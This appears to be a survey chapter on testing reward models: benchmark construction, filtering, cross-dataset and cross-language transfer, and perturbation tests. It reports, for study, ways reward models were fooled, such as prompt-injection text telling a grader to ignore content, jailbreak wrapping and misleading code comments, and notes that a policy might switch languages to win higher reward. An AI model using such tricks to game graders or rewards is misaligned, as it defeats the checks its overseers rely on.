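Suppose a reward model scores the seven colours between 4.6 and 5.0, and scores "brown" 3.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model meets both conditions. Now suppose it scores "red" 5.0, "green" 3.2 and "brown" 3.0, with the other colours between "red" and "green". The gap is 0.2 and the spread is 1.8, so the model fails the second condition. Ordinary accuracy can't detect this failure, because every correct answer still scores higher than "brown". But a policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" for no good reason.

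### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each case in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus. In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 77.2, when Malik and colleagues used it as a judge. Two trained reward models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B (76.7) and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (76.5), were close behind, as was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5). The models' strengths differ, though. QRM-Gemma scored 95.8 on Safety but only 37.2 on Precise Instruction Following, where Gemini scored 55.3.

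Published scores have risen since then, though they are hard to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, scored 68.27 as a judge on its own and 86.78 with a short guide for each domain. A language model wrote the guides after studying the judge's attempts at 100 of the benchmark's own cases, and the team then tested the judge on the remaining cases. The team left out Ties, so the fair comparison is with the 2025 scores on the other five domains, where the best of the 25 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 77.0. Other systems may have passed 86.78 by late 2026.

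Nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's gain came from Precise Instruction Following, which rose from 45.0 to 76.1, and Safety, which rose from 68.0 to 96.4. The Safety guide may partly have taught the judge this benchmark's rules about refusals, which would be less useful on a service with different rules. Yue and colleagues report that their guides also help on related domains, but the 100 cases came from the same source as the test cases, so the result is only weak evidence about unfamiliar cases.

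### Working from a list of scenarios

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models cope with changes of context. For instance, people usually want a summary to be concise, but not necessarily a story. For helpfulness, the team listed 37 scenarios under 12 tasks, such as literary translation, supportive conversation and fixing code. For harmlessness, they listed 12 scenarios, including privacy, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. They adapted both lists from earlier classifications.

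The team then looked for real prompts for each scenario. They kept prompts that were in English (except for translation tasks), were under 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, came from conversations of fewer than five turns and did not closely resemble one another. Language models and people sorted these prompts into scenarios, with at least one person checking each prompt. Finally, the team dropped prompts that a weak language model handled well, which left 2,134 prompts for helpfulness and 1,021 for harmlessness.

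Fourteen language models wrote the responses. GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then graded every response from 1 to 5 against them. Two responses formed a pair if their grades differed by less than 2.5 points but were not equal. The paper reports over 18,000 pairs, although the counts in its appendix add up to 17,131.

The label on each pair therefore comes from a single language model, GPT-4. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge 200 sampled pairs, the human judgments matched GPT-4's on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Scores in the high 80s may partly measure how closely a reward model's preferences match GPT-4's.

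*RMB* also has lists in which a model must rank one response above all the others. These are much harder than pairs. GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists.

### Where accuracy varied

The reward models' accuracy varied widely across the harmlessness scenarios but fairly little across the helpfulness tasks. The table covers five of the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues tested and shows the percentage of pairs each got right. "Specialised advice" means financial, medical and legal advice.

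| Model | Helpfulness, worst to best task | Specialised advice | Violent crimes | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5–86.2 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 80.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 73.3–85.5 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 75.1 |
| Mistral Large | 78.6–85.7 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 48.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 78.4–84.1 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 73.4–84.5 | 91.1 | 82.4 | 86.6 |

Eurus-RM-7B got 69.3% of the harmlessness pairs right overall, but 89.3% on specialised advice and only about half on sexual content. The low score on sexual content could mean that the model misunderstood the requests. It could also mean that the model learned a more permissive rule than GPT-4's, since people disagree about whether a chatbot should write erotica. The paper reports human agreement for harmlessness as a whole, not for each scenario, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

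The model rankings showed a similar pattern. A model that ranked high on one helpfulness task usually ranked high on the others, with code and translation as partial exceptions. For harmlessness, rankings agreed closely across the scenarios about sexual offences, but they were weak predictors of rankings on privacy or specialised advice. An evaluator who leaves out a harmlessness scenario therefore can't safely infer its results from the others.

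Zhou and colleagues also conclude that it is hard for a reward model to do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, based on a rank correlation of −0.57 between the two among the ten models with the highest combined scores. But selecting models this way tends to produce a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one measure can make the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in the paper's main results, the correlation is about +0.7.

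The two benchmarks can disagree about which reward models are good. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) still uses both as standard tests. In its results, Eurus-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-RM-34B score 58.1, 53.4 and 45.5 on *RewardBench 2*, but 65.5, 67.1 and 72.0 on the pairs in *RMB*, which reverses their order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the benchmarks differ in format as well as prompts, but someone choosing among these three would pick a different one depending on the test.

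### A test set for long responses

General benchmarks contain few examples of some conditions, so researchers sometimes build a test set for one specific condition. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built *Long-form RewardBench* for long responses. They say existing benchmarks mostly use responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, whereas the preferred responses in their set average 3,208 tokens.

The prompts come from existing datasets and fall into five subsets: open questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the prompts from 1 to 10, and the team kept those above 7. More than 15 language models wrote responses. For the first four subsets, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and graded the responses, and the team matched one response with three that had lower grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response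 beat all three. The reasoning subset instead pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. The paper gives a total of 1,816 cases, but the five subsets add up to 1,584.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a small trained reward model, had the best overall score at 74.9, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4. Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models perform significantly worse on long responses, but their results don't clearly support this. The 22 models in the main results average only about 1.5 points lower here than on *RewardBench 2*, and seven score higher. The two benchmarks also use different prompts and formats, so even a large gap would not have shown that length was the cause.

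There are two other reasons to be cautious about the results. Chosen responses are 44% longer than rejected ones for open questions and 55% longer for answers based on documents, so a reward model that favoured length would have an advantage. Two Skywork models also scored 87.5% and 85.9% on open questions, where no other listed model scored above 61.1%, yet had the two lowest scores on answers based on documents. The paper doesn't discuss this reversal, which might be real or come from swapped columns.

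A separate experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of length much better. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted wrong facts or harmful phrases into one copy of each response, and correct or harmless counterparts into the same places in another, which gave 7,200 pairs. They made one insertion per 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, even though the longer ones contained more errors, and it did worst when the errors were in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was less affected by length but much better at catching errors near the end. The team tested only these two models, so the contrast may not hold for other judges and trained reward models.

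The team also trained reward models on four groups of responses that differed in length. Scalar models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while generative models did better after training on longer responses. Response lengths missing from the training data are therefore not always a problem, even though they count as a response shift.

### What each method can find

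A random sample from a log has roughly the same proportions as the log, so common requests dominate it. *RewardBench 2* has 1,313 prompts from users. If Malik and colleagues had drawn that many at random, a type of request that makes up one in 10,000 would have had a 12% chance of appearing at all. They instead selected prompts for quality and for four target domains, so the set doesn't show how often each kind of request occurs. WildChat itself also differs from other chat logs.

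A scenario list can guarantee that a rare situation gets tested, but only if somebody thought of it. In *RMB*, for example, Zhou and colleagues had language models sort the helpfulness prompts into 12 tasks and mark any that didn't fit as "others". Any prompts marked this way were real requests that the list had failed to anticipate, so they would be a natural place to look for unfamiliar cases. The final benchmark has no "others" category, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts were put in it.

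The number of prompts in each scenario doesn't measure how often it comes up in real use either. Role playing makes up 3.6% of the helpfulness prompts in *RMB*, whereas games and role play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues. Code makes up 11.6% of the *RMB* prompts, against 4.2% for programming in that study. The categories and periods differ, but even if the definitions matched, there would be no reason to expect the same shares after so much selection.

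Giving every scenario the same number of cases makes the scenarios easier to compare, but the average then doesn't reflect any particular service's traffic. On specialised advice and sexual content, Eurus-RM-7B's average accuracy is 68.8% with equal weights, 85.2% if 90% of the traffic is about advice, and 52.4% if 90% is about sexual content. To predict average accuracy for a service, testers therefore need to weight the scenarios by how often they appear in its logs.

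The two methods together would cover more than either alone. A team could group a large log of prompts by topic, take some from every group and add scenarios that the log lacks. The team would still have to decide how narrow to make the groups.

### What the filters remove

All three benchmarks discard many candidate cases, and the papers rarely count them.

| Benchmark | Filter | Reported loss |
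|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Second judge must agree with the first (Factuality) | About 30% of cases |
| *RewardBench 2* | All checks after the initial selection | From about 3,000 prompts to 1,865 |
| *RewardBench 2* | Exclusion of disputed categories (Safety) | Four categories, no count |
| *RMB* | Limits on language, length, turns and similarity | No count |
| *RMB* | Removal of prompts that a weak model handles well | No count |
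| *Long-form RewardBench* | Minimum prompt rating and confirmation by a second judge | No count |

None of the papers measures whether rare cases are removed more often than common ones, but their rules exclude some cases outright. *RMB* can't contain a long conversation or, outside translation, a question in Welsh. For Safety, Malik and colleagues left out subjective matters, unclear requests, and requests that treat the model as human or ask for things a model can't do, because people disagree about the right behaviour. This makes the labels more reliable but removes cases on which a reward model might have learned a rule that some users reject.

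Other losses are inferred. A case in *RewardBench 2* needs at least one correct response. If no model in the pool can answer the earlier question about chancel repairs in Welsh, the case can't enter the test unless a person writes the answer. Requiring two judges to agree probably also removes rare cases, because language models are less reliable on rare subjects and so are more likely to disagree. If both judges make the same mistake, the case stays in with a wrong label, a problem covered in a later section.

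An overall discard rate doesn't show whether a filter removes rare cases more often than common ones. If rare cases made up 1% of the candidates, and the judges agreed on 70% of common cases but only 40% of rare ones, the filter would remove 30.3% of all cases, which is consistent with the "around 30%" that Malik and colleagues report. But it would remove 60% of the rare cases, and their share of the test would fall from 1% to less than 0.6%.

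The closest to direct evidence is an experiment in *RMB*, in which Zhou and colleagues had two language models judge each helpfulness pair ten times each and recorded how often the 20 verdicts agreed. Human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time on pairs where fewer than 70% of the verdicts agreed, and 79% of the time where more than 90% did. When the researchers gave more weight to lists with consistent verdicts, the list scores of all 16 rescored models rose by 1.3 to 4.8 points. Filtering by agreement therefore tends to remove cases that people dispute, and it makes the test easier. The experiment didn't measure rarity, and disputed cases can be common.

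Other filters probably raise the share of unusual requests. Removing near-duplicates does this by thinning out the most common requests. Dropping prompts that a weak model handles well may do the same, since Godbole and Jia found that unlikely examples tend to be harder. The net effect of filtering on any of these benchmarks is unknown.

This would be easy to check. A 30% loss from Factuality is about 200 discarded cases, so one person could read them all and sort them by topic. The builders could then look up how common each topic is in the original log and compare the discarded cases with the ones they kept.

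## Testing on datasets and languages absent from training

A test case taken from a chat log or a list of scenarios may or may not resemble a given reward model's training data. Researchers can control this by training the model themselves on one source of preference pairs and holding back some of those pairs for testing. They then compare the model's accuracy on the held-back pairs with its accuracy on pairs from other sources.

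Comparing a reward model's accuracy on its training source with its accuracy on a new source is misleading if one source is harder than the other. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a set of human judgments about helpful responses. It got 79.3% of the held-back HelpSteer3 pairs right, but only 61.0% of the pairs in Anthropic Helpful, another helpfulness dataset. When they trained the same base model on Anthropic Helpful, it got only 72.6% of that dataset's held-back pairs right. So 6.7 points of the roughly 18-point drop reflect a harder test, and the rest comes from training on a different source.

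### Translated summaries

In their 2023 translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues tested a small OpenAssistant reward model whose training data included the English summaries. The table averages the results for French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
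| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Some of this loss may come from the translation software, which can make the better of two summaries worse.

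The model made more mistakes with translated responses than with English, but it probably stayed almost as confident. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives 86.8% for English and 85.7% for translated responses. For translated prompts, the same sum gives 81.1%, so confidence fell by more than accuracy, and calibration improved.

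In their other experiment, LeVine and colleagues changed words at random, which let them increase the shift gradually. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, as it had with the translations. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original English. But a perfectly calibrated model can still be useless, for example if its confidence is always 50% and it is right half the time.

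Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. The model may have scored the summaries mostly without comparing them to the original text. If so, it handled unfamiliar prompts only because it made little use of any prompt. A reward model for mathematics, where the right answer depends on the question, could behave very differently.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases from the scores

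The OOD detector that LeVine and colleagues built from the two reward scores computes an energy score,

E = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

and treats a high value as a sign that the case is unfamiliar. The method comes from classifiers, where an input that resembles the training data usually gets a high score for at least one class.

They measured the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random translated case has a higher energy than a random English one, for which guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 63.1% for translated prompts, 72.8% for translated responses and 77.1% for translations of both. If their second measure is defined in the usual way, a threshold that accepts 95% of the English cases would also accept about 60% of the cases with both sides translated and about 71% of those with only one side translated, which is too many for the detector to work as a safeguard by itself.

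The method is also a problem for reward models because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the difference between two scores, while the energy depends on their level. The energy is −2.3 for scores of 2 and 1, and −12.3 for scores of 12 and 11. Two poor responses in ordinary English could also get low scores, and the detector would then flag them as unfamiliar.

### From one preference dataset to another

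Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The tables show the percentage of test pairs that their Llama models got right after training on each dataset's own labels. Each diagonal entry is the result on held-out pairs from the dataset the model was trained on.

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
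| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

On helpfulness, the model trained on each dataset scores best on that dataset's test. On harmlessness, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scores worst on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, behind a model trained on RAIL, which has less than a third as many training pairs. The Qwen models show the same pattern. Training on data from a different source than the test can therefore work better than training on data from the same source.

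Across both model families and all 24 combinations of source and target, models trained on the other dataset's labels score an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the target's own labels. The gap is much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points).

The main experiment concerns weak-to-strong training, in which a small "teacher" model labels data for a larger "student". It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher, with 1 billion parameters for Llama or 1.7 billion for Qwen, learns from half of the source's training pairs and labels the other half. An 8-billion-parameter student then learns from those labels. Neither trains on the target dataset. Le and colleagues use three measures:

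- Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source.
- Absolute OOD Gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the target.
- Net Transfer Score is the Absolute OOD Gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source relative to the teacher. If the student lost nothing, the two scores are equal.

All three differ in one row of their results, for a Llama student whose training also rewarded confident predictions, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target.

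| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% |
| Student | 71.91% | 61.02% |

The Raw Gain is 71.91 − 74.03 = −2.12 and the Absolute OOD Gain is 61.02 − 52.96 = 8.06, so the Net Transfer Score is 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94.

The positive scores mean only that the student did better than its teacher on the target, and the teacher was barely better than chance. The student is still 11.6 points behind the Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels. Readers need the raw accuracies to interpret these scores.

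The clearest failure of transfer is from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with the Qwen models. The teacher and the student trained in the standard way both scored 59.4% on the target, and a strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 58.4%. SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons to help the weak one label the data, raised the student's score to 67.6%. But on HelpSteer3 the SEAM student scored only 64.2%, compared with the teacher's 75.7%. Gains on the source dataset also may not carry over to the target. With Llama, the standard student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless but only matched it on RAIL.

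Le and colleagues propose a method called ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal representations move away from those of the original model. The standard student lost 5.2 points on the targets from changing datasets and another 1.15 from weak labels. ANCHOR reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.23 points but left the larger loss from changing datasets. On the difficult Qwen transfer, it scored 56.8%, worse than standard training.

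In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a similar protocol with five datasets and also tested the models on related parts of *RewardBench*. They report that nearly all the out-of-distribution results of the implicit reward models, trained with DPO, converged around 50%, but their table shows large differences between training sets. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, DPO accuracy on *RewardBench* was about 76% after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, but only 15% after training on Anthropic Helpful. The average over the five training sets was 47%, which is close to chance and hides the fact that the model trained on Anthropic Helpful consistently preferred the wrong response.

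### Tests that separate two rules

A reward model can pass a test on unfamiliar data by following a wrong rule that gives the same answers as the right one. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tested for this with 69 pairs of training and test sets in eight categories. In most categories, they varied features such as subject, difficulty or format between the two sets. In the other two, they trained models on data where a wrong rule also worked and tested them on data where it failed. For instance, in one training set all the preferred responses were shorter than the rejected ones, and in the matching test set they were longer.

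Transfer between subjects was often good. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, correctly judged 84% of comparisons about American history after training on Python programming. But after training on ordinary instructions and multiple-choice questions, it preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

The reward model agreed with the correct labels on only 66% of test cases. It agreed on 70% with a simple baseline that picks whichever response is more predictable to the language model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reward models more easily learn features that are common in internet text, though they call their evidence for this weak.

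To tell whether a model failed because its training didn't transfer or because the task was beyond it, they also fine-tuned it on up to 650 examples of the target task and called the resulting accuracy its "target-tuned capability". "Elicitation" is the transferred accuracy divided by this capability. For American history, elicitation was 87%, which implies a capability of about 97%. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. Random choices on the same task would give an elicitation of 52%, so 60% would be a poor result.

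Clymer and colleagues combined 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark called GENIES. They chose these shifts partly because LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method, transferred badly on them, so GENIES shows that these failures exist but can't show how common they are. The best of seven training methods, Mass Mean Shift, scores responses along a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good examples from bad ones. It was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. It did better than LoRA overall on GENIES, but the choice of shifts put LoRA at a disadvantage. Across all the shifts in subject, difficulty and format, the two methods improved on the baseline by the same amount.

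### The same cases in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating *RewardBench* into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then removed cases with several translation errors or with ideas specific to English, which left 2,869 pairs per language. A separate set of 800 pairs in the benchmark tests whether reward models can pick the better of two translations.

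Generative reward models scored an average of 3 points lower in other languages than in English, while scalar and implicit models scored more than 8 points lower. The largest drops were about 6 points for generative models and over 13 for the other types. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. On translated chat, Gemma 2 9B, a generative model, lost 0.6 points, while URM-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of similar size, lost 20.8. URM's overall accuracy ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish.

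Translation quality accounts for part of such losses. Replacing Google Translate with a weaker system lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. A 3-point loss in a language that Google translates badly could therefore come mostly from the translation rather than the reward model.

Those results are now two years old. The easy comparisons in *RewardBench*'s translated cases no longer separate the best models as well, but the hard ones remained difficult for a while. In *M-Prometheus* (2025), GPT-4o got 95.6% of the ordinary chat pairs right in Hindi but only 62.4% of the Chat Hard pairs, where most of the open judges scored near or below 50%. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, outperform the models in the original study.

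A reward model can be accurate in every language and still score some languages higher than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight reward models and judges the same cases in English and in translation. The evaluators tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Among the four trained reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

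Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this bias, because raising both scores by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The bias matters when a system accepts every response above a fixed score. In safety tests, one Skywork model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same threshold for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A policy in training might also learn to switch languages for a higher reward, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

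They describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues translated the texts by machine and filtered the output. The texts may therefore differ in quality as well as language. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the energy detector, which uses low scores as a sign of unfamiliar text, because the trained reward models gave English the lowest average score.

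Translated tests also keep the subjects and assumptions of the originals. Two later test sets start from local material instead:

- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built 8,576 cases about ten cultures from sources such as the World Values Survey. Each case has one suitable response and three based on the wrong cultural information. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, where guessing gives 25%, and questions about values were the hardest.
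- Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, had native speakers adapt prompts for 47 language varieties and rate the responses. Without further training, language models that graded both responses together matched people's verdict of win, loss or tie on 50% to 59% of pairs. When they graded each response separately, they matched on only 37% to 45%.

Test scores are harder to compare across languages when the cases use local material. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% on the German cases and 71.5% on the English ones, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that it judges German better. A fair comparison would need parallel cases, which a test of local preferences can't provide because it needs cases with no exact parallel in other languages.

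Coverage of small languages is still limited. MM-Eval, another benchmark, has a subset covering 122 languages, but according to *mR3* (2025) its main subsets cover only 18.

### Why accuracy falls on another dataset

A drop in accuracy can have several causes, because datasets differ in their labels as well as their content. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several annotators graded each comparison in HelpSteer3, Anthropic's labellers simply chose between two responses, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. A model trained on HelpSteer3 may do badly on Anthropic Helpful because the responses are shorter, or because Anthropic's labellers had different preferences.

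Random labelling errors in the test set are the easiest cause to check. They pull every model's measured accuracy towards 50%, even if the model was trained on the target dataset. They can't have created the 11.7-point gap between the two Llama models on Anthropic Helpful, because they would have narrowed it. They also can't bring a model that is better than chance below 50%, so the 15% that Phi-2 scored after DPO training must have another cause, such as a learned rule that ranks the wrong response higher on the new data.

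It also helps to compare reward models with simple baselines. Always picking the longer response gives 59% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 58.4% on this dataset, no better than that baseline.

To separate changed preferences from unfamiliar content, researchers would need to relabel some of the target dataset using the source's instructions and, ideally, its annotators, which none of the cross-dataset studies above did. Suppose a reward model gets 75% accuracy on its source and 61% on the target. If it gets 74% on the same target pairs with the new labels, nearly all of the drop came from a different labelling rule. If it still gets 61%, the content is the more likely cause. Comparing labels from two independent groups of annotators would show how noisy the new labels are.

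Translation comes closer to a controlled test because it keeps the original labels, but speakers of the new language may disagree with them. In *M-RewardBench*, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially agreed with the labels on 80% to 87% of the sampled pairs. Many disagreements were over safety, where annotators preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators. After filtering and revision, agreement was 94% to 98%. It was higher partly because the annotators had accepted the benchmark's rule, which they wouldn't necessarily apply themselves.

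Transfer may also fail because training on one set of preferences makes others harder to recover. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) argues this using PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. In a small Llama model, the average internal activations for chosen and rejected responses were closer together after preference training than before. This is consistent with the argument, but the smaller distance alone doesn't show that the model can no longer tell the responses apart.

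### When the training data are unknown

If a company keeps a reward model's training data secret, a high test score could mean that the model generalises well or that its developers trained it on the test pairs.

Unknown training data can also exaggerate a drop. Suppose a reward model gets 85% of new pairs right in both English and Hindi, but has memorised the answers to 40% of the English test. It will score 91% in English and 85% in Hindi, a gap of 6 points even though it is no weaker in Hindi. This risk applies to *M-RewardBench*, which Malik and colleagues list among the benchmarks that reuse existing prompts.

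Training one's own reward model only partly solves the problem. Le and colleagues started from Llama and Qwen models that had already been trained, and they can't rule out that this earlier training included some of the six datasets. Their comparisons between training methods are still fairly reliable, since each method started from the same models.

Evaluators can collect new preference pairs after a public model's release. Those pairs can't be in the model's training data, so a good score on them rules out memorisation. It doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar cases, because the new pairs may closely resemble the training data.

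## Rewriting existing test cases

Evaluators can save the time needed to collect and label new preference pairs by modifying pairs that already have labels. These modifications, called perturbations, change a pair's form, for instance by rewording it or adding typos, but should leave the better response better. The old label still applies, so if the reward model ranked the original pair correctly and now prefers the other response, it has made an error. Translated test sets such as *M-RewardBench* use the same idea by changing the language.

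Evaluators usually report how far pairwise accuracy falls after the change, which can hide reversals because pairs the model newly gets right offset pairs it newly gets wrong. A model that scores 90% both before and after may have reversed its ranking on none of the pairs or on as many as 20% of them, half in each direction.

### Twenty-eight changes to *RewardBench*

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 changes to pairs from *RewardBench*. One of their examples is a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean, where the chosen response names two and the rejected one names three. The changes fall into three classes:

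- Controlled changes follow a fixed template. One of them puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of each response.
- Naturalistic changes imitate noise in real text. One replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, so "ocean" becomes "pcean".
- Domain-targeted changes apply to one kind of task. For Python programs, one change adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one, which has no effect on what either program does.

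The team tested ten leading models from the December 2024 *RewardBench* leaderboard, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Seven were scalar and three were generative. The table shows some of the largest drops.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and responses | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
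| Put the chosen response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Encode the prompt by moving each letter two places along the alphabet | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
| Add "# bad" to correct code and "# good" to faulty code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
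| Wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat refusals | Self-taught-evaluator-Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 8% |

Many of the other changes had much smaller effects. Typos usually caused a drop of 10 points or less, and adding a made-up Twitter handle to the end of the text caused a drop of at most 2.

Eight of the ten models scored below 50% on the "# bad" and "# good" test. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to both programs instead, nine of the ten lost no more than 7 points. An odd comment alone therefore has little effect on most models' accuracy, but the models score code partly by whether a comment praises or condemns it.

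The maths result exposes a flaw in *RewardBench*. Its correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and its wrong ones always put it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could choose correctly without checking the maths. Skywork scored 73% after the swap, which suggests that it relied on the format for some pairs but judged most by their content. InternLM2-20B's score did not drop.

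Meaningless changes can also raise accuracy. Appending phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompts and responses raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 71% to 83%. The filler changed at least 12% of the model's verdicts, so the higher score is not evidence of better judgment. Rewriting can also change which model ranks first. The most accurate of the seven scalar models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

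### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model more consistent. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. If s is the human score for response y to prompt x, and ỹ is the paraphrase, the model minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α·(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term rewards accuracy. The second, weighted by α = 10, penalises the model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. This is a form of regularisation, an extra penalty that discourages unwanted solutions. The table compares the resulting model with one trained using only the first term.

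| Part of *RewardBench* | Standard: original | Standard: rewritten | Regularised: original | Regularised: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy from rewriting shrank by roughly half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But accuracy on the rewritten pairs rose by only 3.6 points. The rest of the improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the regularised model had a smaller drop even though it was worse on both the original and the rewritten pairs. A small drop is therefore a poor target by itself, and a reward model that ignored the text and always picked the first response could have no drop.

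On Chat Hard, the training hardly changed the loss from paraphrasing (6.6 points against 6.4), but it unexpectedly cut the average loss from the other changes from 17.1 points to 8.9. Wu and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that robustness to paraphrases generalises to unrelated changes.

### Crossing facts with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) varies content and style separately. In one example, a correct answer about Schrödinger's cat contains the word "superposition", and a wrong version replaces it with "entanglement". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a scalar model, gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the error barely affected the score. When the wrong answer also had an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

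Only the chat pairs use small factual changes of this kind. GPT-4o wrote a correct response, and the team then used a jailbreak to make it insert errors. For code and mathematics, they paired a correct attempt by GPT-4o with an incorrect one. For safety, they paired helpful answers with refusals, and the correct choice depends on whether the prompt is harmful.

Every response comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows the percentage of chat comparisons that FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, another scalar model, got right.

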